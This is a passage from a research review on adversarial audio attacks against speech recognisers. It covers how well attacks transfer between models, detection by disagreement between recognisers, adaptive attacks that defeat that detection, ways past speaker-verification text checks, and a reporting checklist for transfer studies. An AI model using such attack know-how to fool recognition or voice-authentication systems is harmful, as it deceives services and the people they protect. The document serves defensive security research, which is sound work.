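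Pizarro and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a random adversarial example produces more disagreement than a random ordinary recording, where guessing gives 0.5. This probability was 0.91 to 0.98 for the wav2vec 2.0 models and a recurrent encoder-decoder, but only 0.75 to 0.86 for Whisper and another Transformer. Separate recognisers should disagree more than three versions of one model with identical weights. Pizarro and colleagues consider running several recognisers impractical because the models need too much memory and their transcripts are hard to merge. Memory is a real constraint, but a detector only has to compare transcripts, not merge them.

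An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise for all three formats at once. In tests on German speech, this produced the chosen sentence in every format, and detection was no better than guessing. The SNR was only 1 to 2.4 dB lower than for the ordinary attack. The same approach could work against several separate recognisers if the attacker has the weights of all of them.

Shared pretraining helps the attacker even without access to those weights, and the 2022 results of Olivier and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose HuBERT-Large, one of their surrogate models, is the recogniser that needs protection. Measured against the attacker's sentences, its transcripts of the 85 adversarial recordings had a WER of 13%, and those of the larger HuBERT-XLarge had a WER of 19%. The two sets of transcripts could therefore differ by as little as 6% or as much as 32%. The table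 repeats this calculation for other recognisers.

| Recogniser compared with HuBERT-Large | Self-supervised pretraining | Greatest difference on ordinary speech | Difference under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Same data | 4% | 6–32% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | Similar data | 5% | 32–57% |
| WavLM base | Broader data | 5% | 66–91% |
| Transformer | None | 4% | At least 81% |

Shared pretraining therefore weakens the defence but does not remove it, and the effect is greatest when the two models are closely related. These results are averages, so some recordings could still produce the same false transcript on both models.

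Transferred errors are less of a problem for detection, because two recognisers that make different mistakes still disagree. But these errors can make it impossible to recover what the speaker said. Olivier and colleagues measured untargeted scores of 100% on all eight target models with self-supervised pretraining, and 63% to 91% on the four without it.

ZQ-Attack is a more serious challenge. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* reports that the attack also worked for all ten commands on Whisper large-v3, at an average SNR of 23.5 dB. If one recording makes every recogniser output the same command, there is no disagreement to detect. But different recordings may have worked on different recognisers, so the published rates don't show how often a single recording fools several at once, which is the figure a defender most needs.

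### Checking the words before the voice

In 2022 Abdullah and colleagues proposed using the poor transfer of attacks between speech recognisers to protect speaker recognition, where attacks transfer more easily. A speech recogniser would first check that the person had said a required phrase, and only then would the system compare the voice. They argued that a transferred attack would fail the text check and never reach the voice comparison.

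The argument holds only if the attacker has to change the words. If the phrase is set, the attacker can start from a recording that already contains it, so they need the transcript to be correct.

The chance of getting past both checks is the chance that the words pass, multiplied by the chance that the voice passes if the words do. By Abdullah and colleagues' argument, the words have almost no chance of passing if the recording doesn't contain the right ones. If it does, their chance should be close to the recogniser's normal accuracy. In 2023, QFA2SR passed as the chosen speaker in 66% of attempts on Jingdong's service, which required a set phrase. If an added text check accepted 95% of those recordings, the rate would fall only to 63%.

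A perturbation aimed at the voice might also cause errors in the transcript, particularly if it is loud. But a strict text check would reject genuine customers too. If the recogniser gets 5% of words wrong, and the errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake in 23% of five-word phrases. The system would therefore have to tolerate some errors, which would also help attackers.

Asking the speaker to say a new random phrase at each attempt would be more useful. There are a million six-digit sequences, so an attacker with recordings of 1,000 of them would have the right one only once in a thousand attempts on average. This protects the system because the attacker has too little time to prepare, not because attacks transfer poorly. The protection would be much weaker against a speech synthesiser that can immediately say any phrase in a voice the system accepts.

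### How much protection secrecy gives

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues pointed out that most defences for image classifiers were designed to stop attackers who exploit transfer. They saw little practical danger in white-box attacks on speech systems, because they had found transfer difficult in speech and attackers rarely have the weights of a product such as Alexa. They advised researchers to focus on defences against attacks shown to work without access to the model, such as signal-processing attacks.

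This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the list of such attacks has grown. In 2024 ZQ-Attack, an optimisation attack, made commercial services output chosen commands without any queries. A defender who still used the 2020 examples would leave it out.

The advice also assumes that an attacker without a model's weights knows little about the model. Abdullah and colleagues noted an exception when they suggested that iFlytek had fine-tuned the model that CommanderSong attacked. Fine-tuning a public model has since become a common way to build a recogniser, so the exception applies to many real systems.

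Nafez and colleagues showed in 2026 that keeping a fine-tuned copy of a public model secret gives little protection. Attacks made on the public model still caused errors in private copies, even after fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of speech. Attacks that produce text chosen by the attacker can also transfer. Olivier and colleagues tested copies of one pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network, fine-tuned on 1, 10 or 960 hours of transcribed speech. Attacks from one copy to another had character-level targeted scores of 43% to 81%, compared with 25% to 46% between separately pretrained models.

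Hiding which public model a company started from may not stop an attacker. Only a limited number of public recognisers are popular and accurate enough to be likely candidates, so an attacker could try several. The transcripts may also reveal the model. For instance, an invented subtitle credit suggests Whisper, and oddly split words suggest a CTC model.

Keeping a recogniser secret still has some value if it was trained from scratch, since there is little evidence that a quiet perturbation can make such a model transcribe one spoken sentence as another. But secrecy is a poor reason to skip white-box tests, which show the damage an attacker could do with a near-perfect surrogate. A defence that withstands these tests should also withstand weaker, transferred attacks. At a minimum, an organisation that fine-tunes a public model should attack the public version and measure the effect on its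 own copy. Defences such as TransferBreaker reduce the damage, but less when the attacker knows how they work.

### What a transfer study should report

Many disagreements about transfer arise because studies measure different things or omit details needed to compare them. Reporting seven items would prevent most of this confusion.

| Item | What to report | Risk if the study leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
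| Goal | Chosen text or any error, and the exact rule for success | Readers mistake frequent errors for control over the output |
| Ancestry | Pretrained model, training data and design of both surrogate and target | Transfer to a close relative passes for transfer to an unrelated model |
| Perturbation size | SNR, type of original audio, and the effect of equally loud random noise | Loudness alone may explain the errors |
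| Chance level | Score of the unaltered audio against the attacker's text | Shared words and letters count as partial success |
| Clean error rate | WER on the same recordings without an attack | Ordinary mistakes count as effects of the attack |
| Attempts | Recordings per command, number of plays, and success rate of a single recording | Many unreliable recordings pass for one reliable attack |
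| Queries | Everything sent to the target model, including tests used to select recordings | Selection passes for transfer |

Leaving out the clean error rate can change which system looks more vulnerable. In the main experiment by Olivier and colleagues, the adversarial recordings had an untargeted score of 76% on M-CTC, a multilingual recogniser, and 63% on Speech2Text, which was trained on English audiobooks. But M-CTC got 21.7% of words wrong on ordinary audiobook recordings, compared with 3.5% for Speech2Text, so the attack added about 55 percentage points to M-CTC's error rate and 60 to that of Speech2Text. The clean rates come from a larger set of recordings, so the five-point gap could be due to chance, but M-CTC no longer looks like the weaker system. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which describes perturbations meant to protect private conversations from transcription, avoids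 this problem by reporting that four commercial services had a WER below 5% on the unaltered recordings.

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. Suppose one attack makes a single recording for each command and succeeds 30% of the time. Another makes ten recordings for each command, each with an independent 10% chance of working, and the command counts as a success if any of them works. The second attack's reported success rate would be 65%, although each of its recordings is only a third as likely to work.

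Studies need to measure chance levels in their own experiments. Olivier and colleagues measured character scores of 19% to 23% for attacks between models trained from scratch, which look like failures against the estimate of 15% to 20% for unrelated sentences. But attacks between pretrained models and models trained from scratch scored only 2% to 11% in the same experiment. If the chance level was that low, the attacks between models trained from scratch may have partly worked. Scoring each model's transcripts of the unaltered recordings against the attacker's sentences would help settle the question.

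Researchers should also rerun each adversarial example on the surrogate model in the same software and numerical format as the target. The rounding experiments show that an attack can fail to produce its exact target sentence even when the weights are identical. Without this check, researchers could blame a failure on differences between the two models when the change of number format alone would have caused it.
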